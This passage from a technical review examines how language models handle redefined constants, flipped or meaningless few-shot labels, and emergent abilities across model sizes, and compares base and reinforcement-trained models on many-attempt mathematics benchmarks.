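The researchers gave each constant new values at three levels. The first was close to the real value, the second was usually very different, and the third was usually unrealistic, such as a negative number. They also replaced each constant with another, first one of roughly similar size and then one of very different size, and called these replacements swaps. They wrote questions at three levels of difficulty. The model usually had to give the first digit at the easiest level, do a simple calculation at the next, and solve a problem with several steps at the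 hardest.

The hardest question for π was "What is the Earth's surface area?" The formula is 4πr², where r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The answers are as follows.

| Value of π | First non-zero digit | π × 3 | Earth's surface area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual value, 3.14159 | 3 | 9.42 | 510 million |
| 4.5 | 4 | 13.5 | 731 million |
| 500 | 5 | 1,500 | 81.2 billion |
| −10 | 1 | −30 | −1.62 billion |
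| The golden ratio, 1.618 | 1 | 4.85 | 263 million |
| Planck's constant, 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ | 6 | 1.99 × 10⁻³³ | 1.08 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Stringli and colleagues sorted responses into four categories. The first, a baseline, was correct answers given without any redefinition. After a redefinition, they classed an answer as correct if it used the new value, anchored if it matched the answer the old value would give, and completely wrong otherwise, including blank answers and refusals. For example, if the prompt redefines π as Planck's constant and asks for the Earth's surface area, an answer of 510 million km² is anchored and an answer of 400 million km² is completely wrong.

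The best-known result comes from tests of three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. On the hardest questions after the hardest swaps, anchoring rose with size from 20% to 33% to 53% when the models wrote their own answers, and from 20% to 73% to 93% in multiple choice. The researchers concluded that larger models reason less flexibly about new definitions.

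Multiple-choice questions may increase anchoring because the old answer is among the options. The model also had to reply with only a letter, which may have discouraged it from working through the problem. Swaps generally caused more anchoring than new values did. Stringli and colleagues suggest that naming two constants makes both of their usual values more prominent. A swap also requires an extra step, because "redefine π as Planck's constant" gives the model no number to copy, so it has to recall one.

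Changing the style of the prompt had a modest effect. On the hardest swaps and questions, a model's highest and lowest anchoring rates across three prompt styles differed by an average of 16 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help much, but showing examples of redefinition questions with their answers gave half of the models their lowest rate. Other researchers have reduced anchoring by changing how a trained model chooses its next token.

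### Whether anchoring grows with size

Each percentage for constants comes from only 15 questions, one per constant. For the free answers, the published anchoring and refusal rates are enough to work out what happened to all 15.

| Hardest swaps and questions, free answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Anchored | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Refused | 4 | 1 | 1 |
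| Wrong in some other way | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The smallest model anchored least, but it gave only one correct answer. It mostly refused or made other mistakes, so its low rate of anchoring doesn't show flexible reasoning. Stringli and colleagues note that larger models gave more correct answers after redefinitions overall. In this test the 70B model did best, but its lead of three questions over the 405B model means little.

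The increase from three anchored answers to eight could also be due to chance. If the smallest and largest models were equally likely to anchor, and each question were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. The multiple-choice gap, from 3 to 14, is much too large to be due to chance.

Anchoring on a hard question also takes a fairly capable model, because the model must recall or calculate the real answer, such as 510 million km² for the Earth's surface area. Without any redefinition, the three Llama models answered 8, 12 and 11 of the 15 hardest questions correctly. Their anchored answers equal 38%, 42% and 73% of those totals, so anchoring still rises with model size, but nearly all of the rise is between the two larger models. The need for the real answer may also help explain why, across all 19 models, those that did better on the hardest questions without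 a redefinition anchored more after a swap, with a correlation of about 0.7. On the easier questions with newly assigned values, better models mostly anchored less.

The trend reverses on the easier questions. Excluding refusals, free-answer anchoring after the hardest swaps fell from the smallest model to the largest, from 50% to 33% to 27% on the easiest questions and from 40% to 14% to 7% on the middle level. The smallest model attempted only six of the easiest questions, so its 50% is very uncertain. Multiple-choice results were mixed, with anchoring rising from 25% to 47% on the easiest questions and falling from 50% to 20% on the middle ones.

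The results for Mistral's models support the original conclusion more strongly. On the hardest swaps and questions, anchoring in their free-form answers rose with model size, from 27% to 47% to 73%. But the largest model gave the usual answer to 11 questions after the redefinition, when it had answered only 8 correctly before. A redefinition should not make a model better at recalling the real value, so the increase probably reflects random variation or inconsistent marking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the answers and may have made mistakes.

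The results for units are less consistent with a size effect. When Stringli and colleagues gave units their most extreme new values, the three Llama models anchored on 25%, 12.5% and 25% of the hardest questions in free answers, and on 50%, 62.5% and 31% in multiple choice. These figures do not rise steadily with model size, although Stringli and colleagues describe a strong inverse trend for units as well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the study, never anchored on the two harder levels of unit redefinition.

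One possible reason for the difference is that the unit questions nearly always name the unit. A prompt might say that a minute has 100 seconds and then ask how many seconds there are in two minutes. But only 4 of the 15 hardest questions about constants mention the redefined constant. The question about the Earth's surface area, for example, does not mention π. If π is redefined as Planck's constant, the Earth's surface area stays the same, but 4πr² no longer gives it. A model that answers 510 million km² may therefore have understood the redefinition. This argument is weaker for a question about the energy equivalent of 8 grams of mass, because changing the speed of light is more naturally read as a supposition about physics than as a change of notation.

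Stringli and colleagues did not test people on their questions. They cite the perfect human agreement on Redefine, but those items were simpler, so it is unclear how many people would say that the Earth has a surface area of −1.62 billion km². Worked examples may have helped the models partly because they showed that the questions were meant to use the new values.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode also reduced anchoring only slightly, and only in some conditions. Without it, the model anchored on 40% of the hardest questions after the hardest swaps when answering freely, and on 33% in multiple choice. If anchoring were just a hasty response from memory, extra reasoning should have helped more. The small effect would be expected if the model interpreted some questions as being about the real world, but it may also have kept returning to the old value as it reasoned.

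The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its authors drew. On hard questions about swapped constants, especially multiple-choice ones, larger Llama and Mistral models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones. The study does not show that larger models were worse at using a new definition when the question clearly called for it. It also cannot show that memory caused the failures, because it did not test invented constants with the same values. A model may make more errors with 10⁻³⁴ than with 3.14159, whatever the constants are called.

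### How later text can restore the old meaning

In all these tests, the redefinition competes with knowledge in the weights. It can also compete with other text in the prompt, as the sentence about a mouse did when it undid the instruction in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiments. They built their word pairs from 30 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and tried four kinds of sentence between the instruction and the test. In the simplified examples below, the prompt has said that "letter" means "mouse", and the model must then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray".

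| Sentence in between | What it suggests | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" means mouse, as instructed | Almost none |
| The mouse eats crumbs. | "Mouse" still means mouse | Switches back to "mouse" |
| She posted the mouse. | "Mouse" means letter, the reverse of the instruction | Switches back to "mouse" |
| She posted the letter. | "Letter" still means letter | Weakens "letter" without a switch |

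Without the instruction, these sentences had little effect. The model seems to have been sensitive to how each sentence related to the definition. A tendency to repeat recent words could partly explain the two reversals, since both sentences contain "mouse", but it doesn't explain why "letter" became less likely after "She posted the letter".

The test is ambiguous because the instruction told the model how to interpret "letter", but the test measured how often the model wrote it. Someone told that "letter" means "mouse" might reasonably still use "mouse" for the animal. Goworek and Dubossarsky tried other wordings on 56 of the pairs, including one that told the model to change only how it interpreted the words and not how it produced them, and they report the same general pattern with all of the wordings. The increased use of "letter" is therefore not straightforward evidence that the model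 followed the instruction, and some of the increase may come from the instruction having just mentioned the word.

These results come from a single model, which answered without writing out any reasoning, but they suggest another explanation for some anchoring. A question about the Earth's surface area is full of ordinary context, which may weaken a redefinition much as a sentence about a mouse eating crumbs does. If so, removing the value of π from a model's weights would not remove every source of interference.

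### Altered premises in newer models

Stringli and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023, so neither set of scores describes the strongest models of late 2026. Wu and Xiao's retest covers only the short Redefine items, so it does not show how current models would do on swapped constants or base-9 addition.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a looser kind of conflict, in which the prompt changes a fact about the world. Its 220 open-ended questions have no single correct answer and ask about altered premises, such as a world in which smartphones never became popular. GPT-5.4 marked each response on whether it supported the causal links it relied on, and on how well it covered a list of points specific to the question.

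GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The researchers then looked for the causes of failure in responses that scored below 60. Of these, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30.3% of Claude's drifted away from the premise, compared with 35% to 39% for the four other leading models. This category includes drifting back to the real world, which resembles anchoring, but it also covers other departures from the premise. Gaps in the causal explanation were more common than drift for every model, and affected 49% to 70% of the low-scoring responses.

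Wang and colleagues also tested four small models, with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters, which scored between 40.8 and 44.4. The six leading models scored between 52.0 and 64.6. The questions require a great deal of knowledge as well as reasoning, so this gap does not show that the small models were worse at accepting a premise. For example, to explain a world without smartphones, a model has to set aside one fact and use many others, such as how people got online before smartphones and what other portable devices they might have bought.

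## Tests with swapped or meaningless labels

A prompt can also change the meaning of a word without defining it, by giving worked examples that use the word in a new way. Researchers have mostly done this with classification tasks, in which the model gives each piece of text one of a few labels. The example below has two labelled film reviews and a third for the model to label. The last column shows the answer that fits the labelled reviews. Real tests use more examples, often 8 to 32.

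| Version | "A dull, endless film" | "Funny from start to finish" | "I'd happily watch it again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels | negative | positive | positive |
| Flipped labels | positive | negative | negative |
| Meaningless labels | foo | bar | bar |

With normal labels, a model can learn from the examples or rely on the usual meaning of "positive", and we can't tell from a high score which it did. These two methods give different answers when the labels are flipped. When the labels are meaningless, the model can only use the examples to link a label to a sentiment. As Fang and colleagues objected, though, the model can still recognise the task because the reviews are still readable.

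### Random labels

In a fourth version, the researcher picks each label at random, so there is no consistent meaning to learn. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 datasets with six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Most scores were higher with correctly labelled examples than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

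Some other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels are available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. On this account, the examples mainly prompt the model to retrieve a task it has already learned.

Tests with random labels cannot show whether a model would follow a consistent new meaning. Min and colleagues came closer to testing this by making every label wrong, which flips the labels in a two-label task. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

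Later results on random labels are mixed. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that the value of correct labels depends on the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven newer models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 of the same datasets. Scores varied considerably with the share of correct labels, and when at least three quarters of the labels were wrong, adding examples lowered scores.

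Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports reproducing the random-label result in small base models, but with an exception. The models had to label short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight examples had the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" for descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers. This would also help explain why random labels do little harm, since they leave the list unchanged. But preferring "cat" is not clearly a mistake, because "always answer cat" is a reasonable guess at the task when every example has that answer.

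### Flipped labels and model size

The best-known study of flipped labels is *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, by Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gave each model 16 examples per label, so 32 in a two-label task, and scored its answers by the normal labels even when the examples were flipped. A model that follows flipped labels therefore gets a low score. If it normally classifies 90% of reviews correctly, it should score 10% when it reverses all its answers.

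| Family | Parameters | Training | Accuracy with every example flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | Base | About 50% at best, never clearly below |
| InstructGPT | Not published | Post-trained | Down to 22.5% |
| Codex | Not published | Trained on code | Well below 50% for the largest model |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Base | Down to 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Post-trained | Not below guessing |

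The smaller models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while the accuracy of the largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Wei and colleagues called the ability to override a usual meaning an emergent ability of large models. They found that GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, which meant it could drop the usual meaning but not reverse it. They therefore counted even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model, so their division between small and large models did not depend only on size. The PaLM series gives clearer evidence about size because its three models had the same training data.

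A score near 50% is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model normally classifies a fraction a of the texts correctly, and flipped examples make it reverse a fraction f of its answers. Its accuracy by the normal labels is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If a is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any f. The largest GPT-3 was only guessing on two of the tasks even with normal labels, so its flipped scores on those tasks cannot show whether it dropped the usual meaning. For text-davinci-002, the two average scores give an f of about 0.84, so it reversed roughly five answers in six.

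The tests with meaningless labels provide the control that the tests with π lacked. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, scored 94% with "foo" and "bar" but followed flipped labels only about 20% of the time. It could learn new labels from examples, so the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" must have caused most of its failure to follow flipped labels. Even the smallest InstructGPT model scored 80% on these reviews with meaningless labels. Harder tasks required a larger model. When judging whether one sentence follows from another with meaningless labels, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance, and only the largest did well.

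Models still rely heavily on knowing the words in the text when the labels are "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues replaced a growing share of those words with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally did no better than guessing once 25% to 50% of the words had been replaced. When every word was replaced, even the largest models failed on almost all the tasks.

Wei and colleagues also ran a test that needed hardly any knowledge of language. Each example was a list of numbers, labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum of them passed a threshold. All three PaLM models beat guessing on lists of up to eight numbers, and size made little difference. This is more encouraging than the sentiment results for the idea of a small model that reasons with less memorised knowledge. However, the largest Codex model could handle lists of 64 numbers, while the smaller ones did no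 better than guessing at about 16. They could not tell why the largest model did better, since OpenAI had not published how the Codex models differed.

Post-training made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on instructions and worked examples, which use ordinary labels. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But no Flan-PaLM model did better than guessing on flipped labels. Wei and colleagues concluded that the training improved learning from examples but strengthened the usual meanings even more. This may not be true of all post-training, since text-davinci-002 had also been post-trained and followed flipped labels best. A later method, symbol tuning, trains models on meaningless labels to make them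 rely more on the examples.

### Can small models flip labels?

Later work supports the trend with size but not the idea that only very large models can follow flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports a larger repeat of the experiment, with 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five runs. Larger models were again more influenced by flipped labels, both with and without post-training. The paper calls this sensitivity to noise, which is fair if the flipped labels are mistakes and not a new convention. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found the same trend among much smaller models. Across four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the larger models leaned more towards the flipped answer.

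Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot flip their labels at all. He tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight flipped examples. His main evidence is that the "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label and its flipped counterpart, was exactly zero in every condition. But no answer can match both, since the true label for a positive review is POS and the flipped one is NEG. The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly, so it provides no evidence for his claim.

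His more useful figures are for the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which matched the flipped labels on 52.6% of answers in one set of film reviews and 51.6% in another. With only two labels, each figure is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the original labels. Eight flipped examples therefore cut that accuracy from over 90% to about 50%, so the usual meanings no longer determined the model's answers. But guessing would give much the same result, so the model may not have learned the new meanings.

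The table below gives the results for all eight models on the first set of reviews. The last column gives an estimate of f, the share of answers the model reversed, calculated with the formula above. An estimate near 50% could also mean that the model was guessing.

| Model | Correct after 8 normal examples | Matches flipped labels after 8 flipped examples | Estimated share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
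| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 62.6% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 92.5% | 52.6% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 90.7% | 44.2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 91.8% | 39.1% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | 93.1% | 37.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B, post-trained | 84.2% | 33.1% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 90.7% | 18.4% | 11% |

The base Llama model matched the flipped labels more than half the time, which Wei and colleagues had treated as the sign that a model has overridden a label's usual meaning. It also matched them more often than its post-trained version did on four of the five two-label tasks, which agrees with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

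More examples might well have changed the result. The post-trained Llama model matched 13% of the flipped labels after one example, 24% after two, 31% after four and 53% after eight, the most tested. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began by telling the model to classify the review as POS or NEG, which encourages the usual reading of those labels. Wei and colleagues used plain "Input" and "Output" headings. When they tried headings that named the task, the smallest Codex model got worse at learning meaningless labels on all three datasets tested, while the largest was hardly affected.

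The rise probably would not have continued to normal performance. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance but then stopped improving. Even with the longest prompts, their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels. The models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones but more slowly than normal ones, as one would expect if the usual meanings interfered. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models still performed poorly with prompting alone when "Yes" and "No" were swapped, and that changing their weights helped considerably.

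Wang, Tse and Zhu are more optimistic about small models. All seven of their models improved with flipped examples when scored by the flipped labels. But the researchers measured the improvement over a prompt with no examples, which is a very low starting point. A model that normally gets 80% of a two-label task right scores 20% by the flipped labels before it has seen any examples, so it could gain 30 points by guessing at random.

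A small model's training may matter as much as its size. Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024), in *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, trained models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters on prompts in which the worked examples and the question shared a pattern of reasoning. Both models did nearly as well with meaningless labels as with normal ones. The smaller model still relied on the labels' usual meanings when they were flipped, though less than earlier models trained on many more tasks.

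### Why size seems to help in one test and hurt in another

Larger models have tended to do better with flipped labels but worse on some redefinitions. The two kinds of test differ in several ways that could explain the opposite trends.

| | Flipped labels | Redefined symbols and constants |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt conveys the new meaning | Up to 32 worked examples | Usually one statement |
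| What the model has to do | Classify a text and swap two labels | Pick out a digit, calculate or solve a longer problem |
| Models tested | Base and post-trained | Mostly base on Redefine; Stringli and colleagues used newer commercial and open models |
| Result if the model is bad at the usual task | About 50%, which looks like a failure to flip | Little anchoring, which can look like flexibility |

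Differences between base and post-trained models cannot fully explain the opposite trends, because the base PaLM models show both. As they got larger, they followed flipped labels more readily but did worse on the Redefine questions. Post-training may still affect the two tests differently. Flan-PaLM's training made it less likely to follow flipped examples, whereas some recent post-trained models follow Redefine's stated definitions almost perfectly. Training a model to follow instructions could plausibly help it use a stated definition but do little to help it infer a meaning from examples. None of these researchers compared stated definitions and inferred meanings on the same model.

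The amount of evidence in the prompt is a more promising explanation. One statement that π is 462 may not outweigh a strong association, but 32 consistent examples might. A larger model could have stronger associations and also learn more from each example, so it would keep the usual meaning after a single statement and switch to the new one after many examples. Two results fit this account. Llama's agreement with flipped labels rose steeply with the number of examples, and in Wei and colleagues' tests with meaningless labels, extra examples helped large models more than small ones.

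The difficulty of the calculations probably explains part of the results for constants. In free answers, larger Llama models anchored more than smaller ones on the hardest questions and less on the easier ones. But this difficulty cannot explain the decline on Redefine, where the π question requires only the first digit of a number already in the prompt.

The scoring could produce both trends even if model size had no effect on the ability to override a usual meaning. A model that cannot classify reviews appears unable to flip the labels, whereas one that barely knows π appears to accept its new value. Larger models are better at classifying reviews and recalling π, so they appear more flexible in the review test and less flexible in the π test. Using meaningless labels partly controls for this in the classification tests.

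Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching the same new meaning to base models of several sizes, using a definition in some tests and varying numbers of examples in others. Both kinds of test would use an invented word as the control.

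## Comparisons across model sizes and stages of training

A small reasoning core will not work if reasoning needs a very large model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that some abilities depend on size. The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay close to what guessing would achieve up to a certain model size, and are much higher beyond it.

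Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that appears only in larger models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

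In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was at fault. PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion.

These sizes are not fixed limits. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could let an ability appear in a smaller model. In one of their examples, further training on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only models with around 100 billion. Another team soon got such training to work in smaller models of a different design. Larger models had usually also been trained with more computation, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

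### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

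| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. Steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published results.

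Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting the wrong tokens, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on whole answers. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there were found using two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one for multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice score can hide progress because it stays at zero until the model gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA by the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps disappeared.

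Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer rose with model size, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this did not fully explain the later rise in scores, because it did not predict the model size at which that rise would happen.

Partial credit can mislead too. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also note that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, still showed a jump when the scoring gave partial credit.

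Which account is right matters a good deal for small models. A model that gets 80% of its steps right already has much of the skill it needs, and training that made it more reliable could raise its share of fully correct answers from 11% to 90%. But that jump still matters in practice, because someone who needs a correct proof has little use for one with two wrong steps out of ten.

### Training loss and the remaining dispute

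Training loss is the average penalty a model incurs for its next-token predictions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) related models' abilities to their loss instead of their size. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On four of twelve tests, including general knowledge and school mathematics, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved quickly. Models with the same loss tended to get similar scores whatever their size. The jumps in general knowledge remained when the researchers scored the models' probabilities instead of their final choices.

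This suggests that a small model could match a larger one if it trained for long enough to reach the same loss. But loss depends on facts as well as reasoning. A reasoning core with little memorised knowledge would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a high loss, even if it reasoned well. The researchers tested ordinary models, in which knowledge and reasoning improve together, so their thresholds may not apply to a reasoning core. Berti and colleagues also cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

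Chance may explain some of the sudden jumps in ability between model sizes. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability seemed to appear, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump, even though a smaller model might have succeeded from another starting point. Other experiments have found sudden changes within a single training run.

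However, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, regardless of how researchers score it. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can overcome some limits of this kind, because it runs through all its layers again for each new token.

Researchers still disagree about how many of the reported jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis of over 5,000 models that found no sharp threshold on any of twelve common tests. They also cite experiments in which the memorisation of facts jumped with model size, even when the researchers measured it by loss. The evidence better supports gradual improvement in some tasks and sharp limits in others than one general rule.

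### Whether emergent abilities are in-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) accept that larger models do better on many tasks but deny that this shows an emergent ability to reason. They attribute the improvement to a combination of in-context learning, memory and skill with language. To separate these factors, they tested 18 models, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks. They compared models with and without instruction tuning, and prompts with and without worked examples.

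Only 2 of 14 supposedly emergent tasks still showed emergence when the models had neither examples in the prompt nor post-training. One tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model can memorise, and the other the grammar of nonsense words, which is a linguistic skill. On the other 12, the models did little better than guessing.

Post-trained models can often solve problems without examples. To explain this, Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to convert an instruction into something that works like a set of examples, a process they call implicit in-context learning. As evidence, they report that a post-trained model without examples solved many of the same tasks as a base GPT model with examples. But the overlap might only mean that some tasks are easier than others for almost any model.

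When a base model fails a task without examples, the reason is also unclear, because it may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that examples often help by showing what kind of answer is wanted. If so, removing them could hide an ability the model has.

A deeper problem is that in-context learning can itself involve reasoning. Many people would say that a model is reasoning when it works out a hidden rule from examples and applies it to a new case. Lu and colleagues' results may therefore show that other abilities depend on in-context learning without showing that in-context learning is not reasoning. They also argue that a model that could reason would not make up facts, but people can reason and still often misremember facts.

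Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made the study outdated. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues could reply that this model had extensive post-training, which they think makes a model's inherent abilities hard to judge. AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, so they clearly do more than recall solutions. But these systems are also heavily post-trained, so their results don't show how much next-token training contributed.

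### Base models with many attempts

Comparing a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning separates the two stages more directly. For mathematics, the model usually writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes solutions with correct final answers more likely and the others less likely. The model may learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

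To find out, researchers give both models many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raised that rate from 1% to 50% would greatly improve the model's score on a single attempt but add little to the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

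Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had left them unable to find some others.

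A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer by chance. Every answer in the American AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and for five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge.

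This evidence also weakens Lu and colleagues' case. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples. The models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, but they solved difficult problems when given enough attempts. These models were newer than the ones Lu and colleagues tested, and their training text may have contained more worked solutions.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems with two sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

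| Model | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 8 billion, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

The smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning disappeared by 256 attempts. But with up to 128 attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter base model, so on this test the training helped roughly as much as doubling the model's size. That result is encouraging for small models, and developers of small reasoning models such as VibeThinker rely on similar training.

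To find which decisions produced the gain, Zhang and colleagues also let the smaller base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the improvement on a single attempt. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. But using a fixed rule to insert "Wait", another of the trained model's habits, lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, as well as the words that introduce one.

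The 4% figure understates the change, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Together, the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did alone. Some of what reinforcement learning had taught was therefore useful on problems that the trained model failed to solve alone. Zhang and colleagues say that this does not settle whether such training creates new reasoning.

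Several other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model can already do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that even where training had changed a model's predictions most, its new top prediction was usually a token that was already plausible under the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model began to solve after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly.

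In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers first taught models to solve problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning then helped the models that knew both methods choose between them, but a model that knew only one did not discover the other.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds new methods

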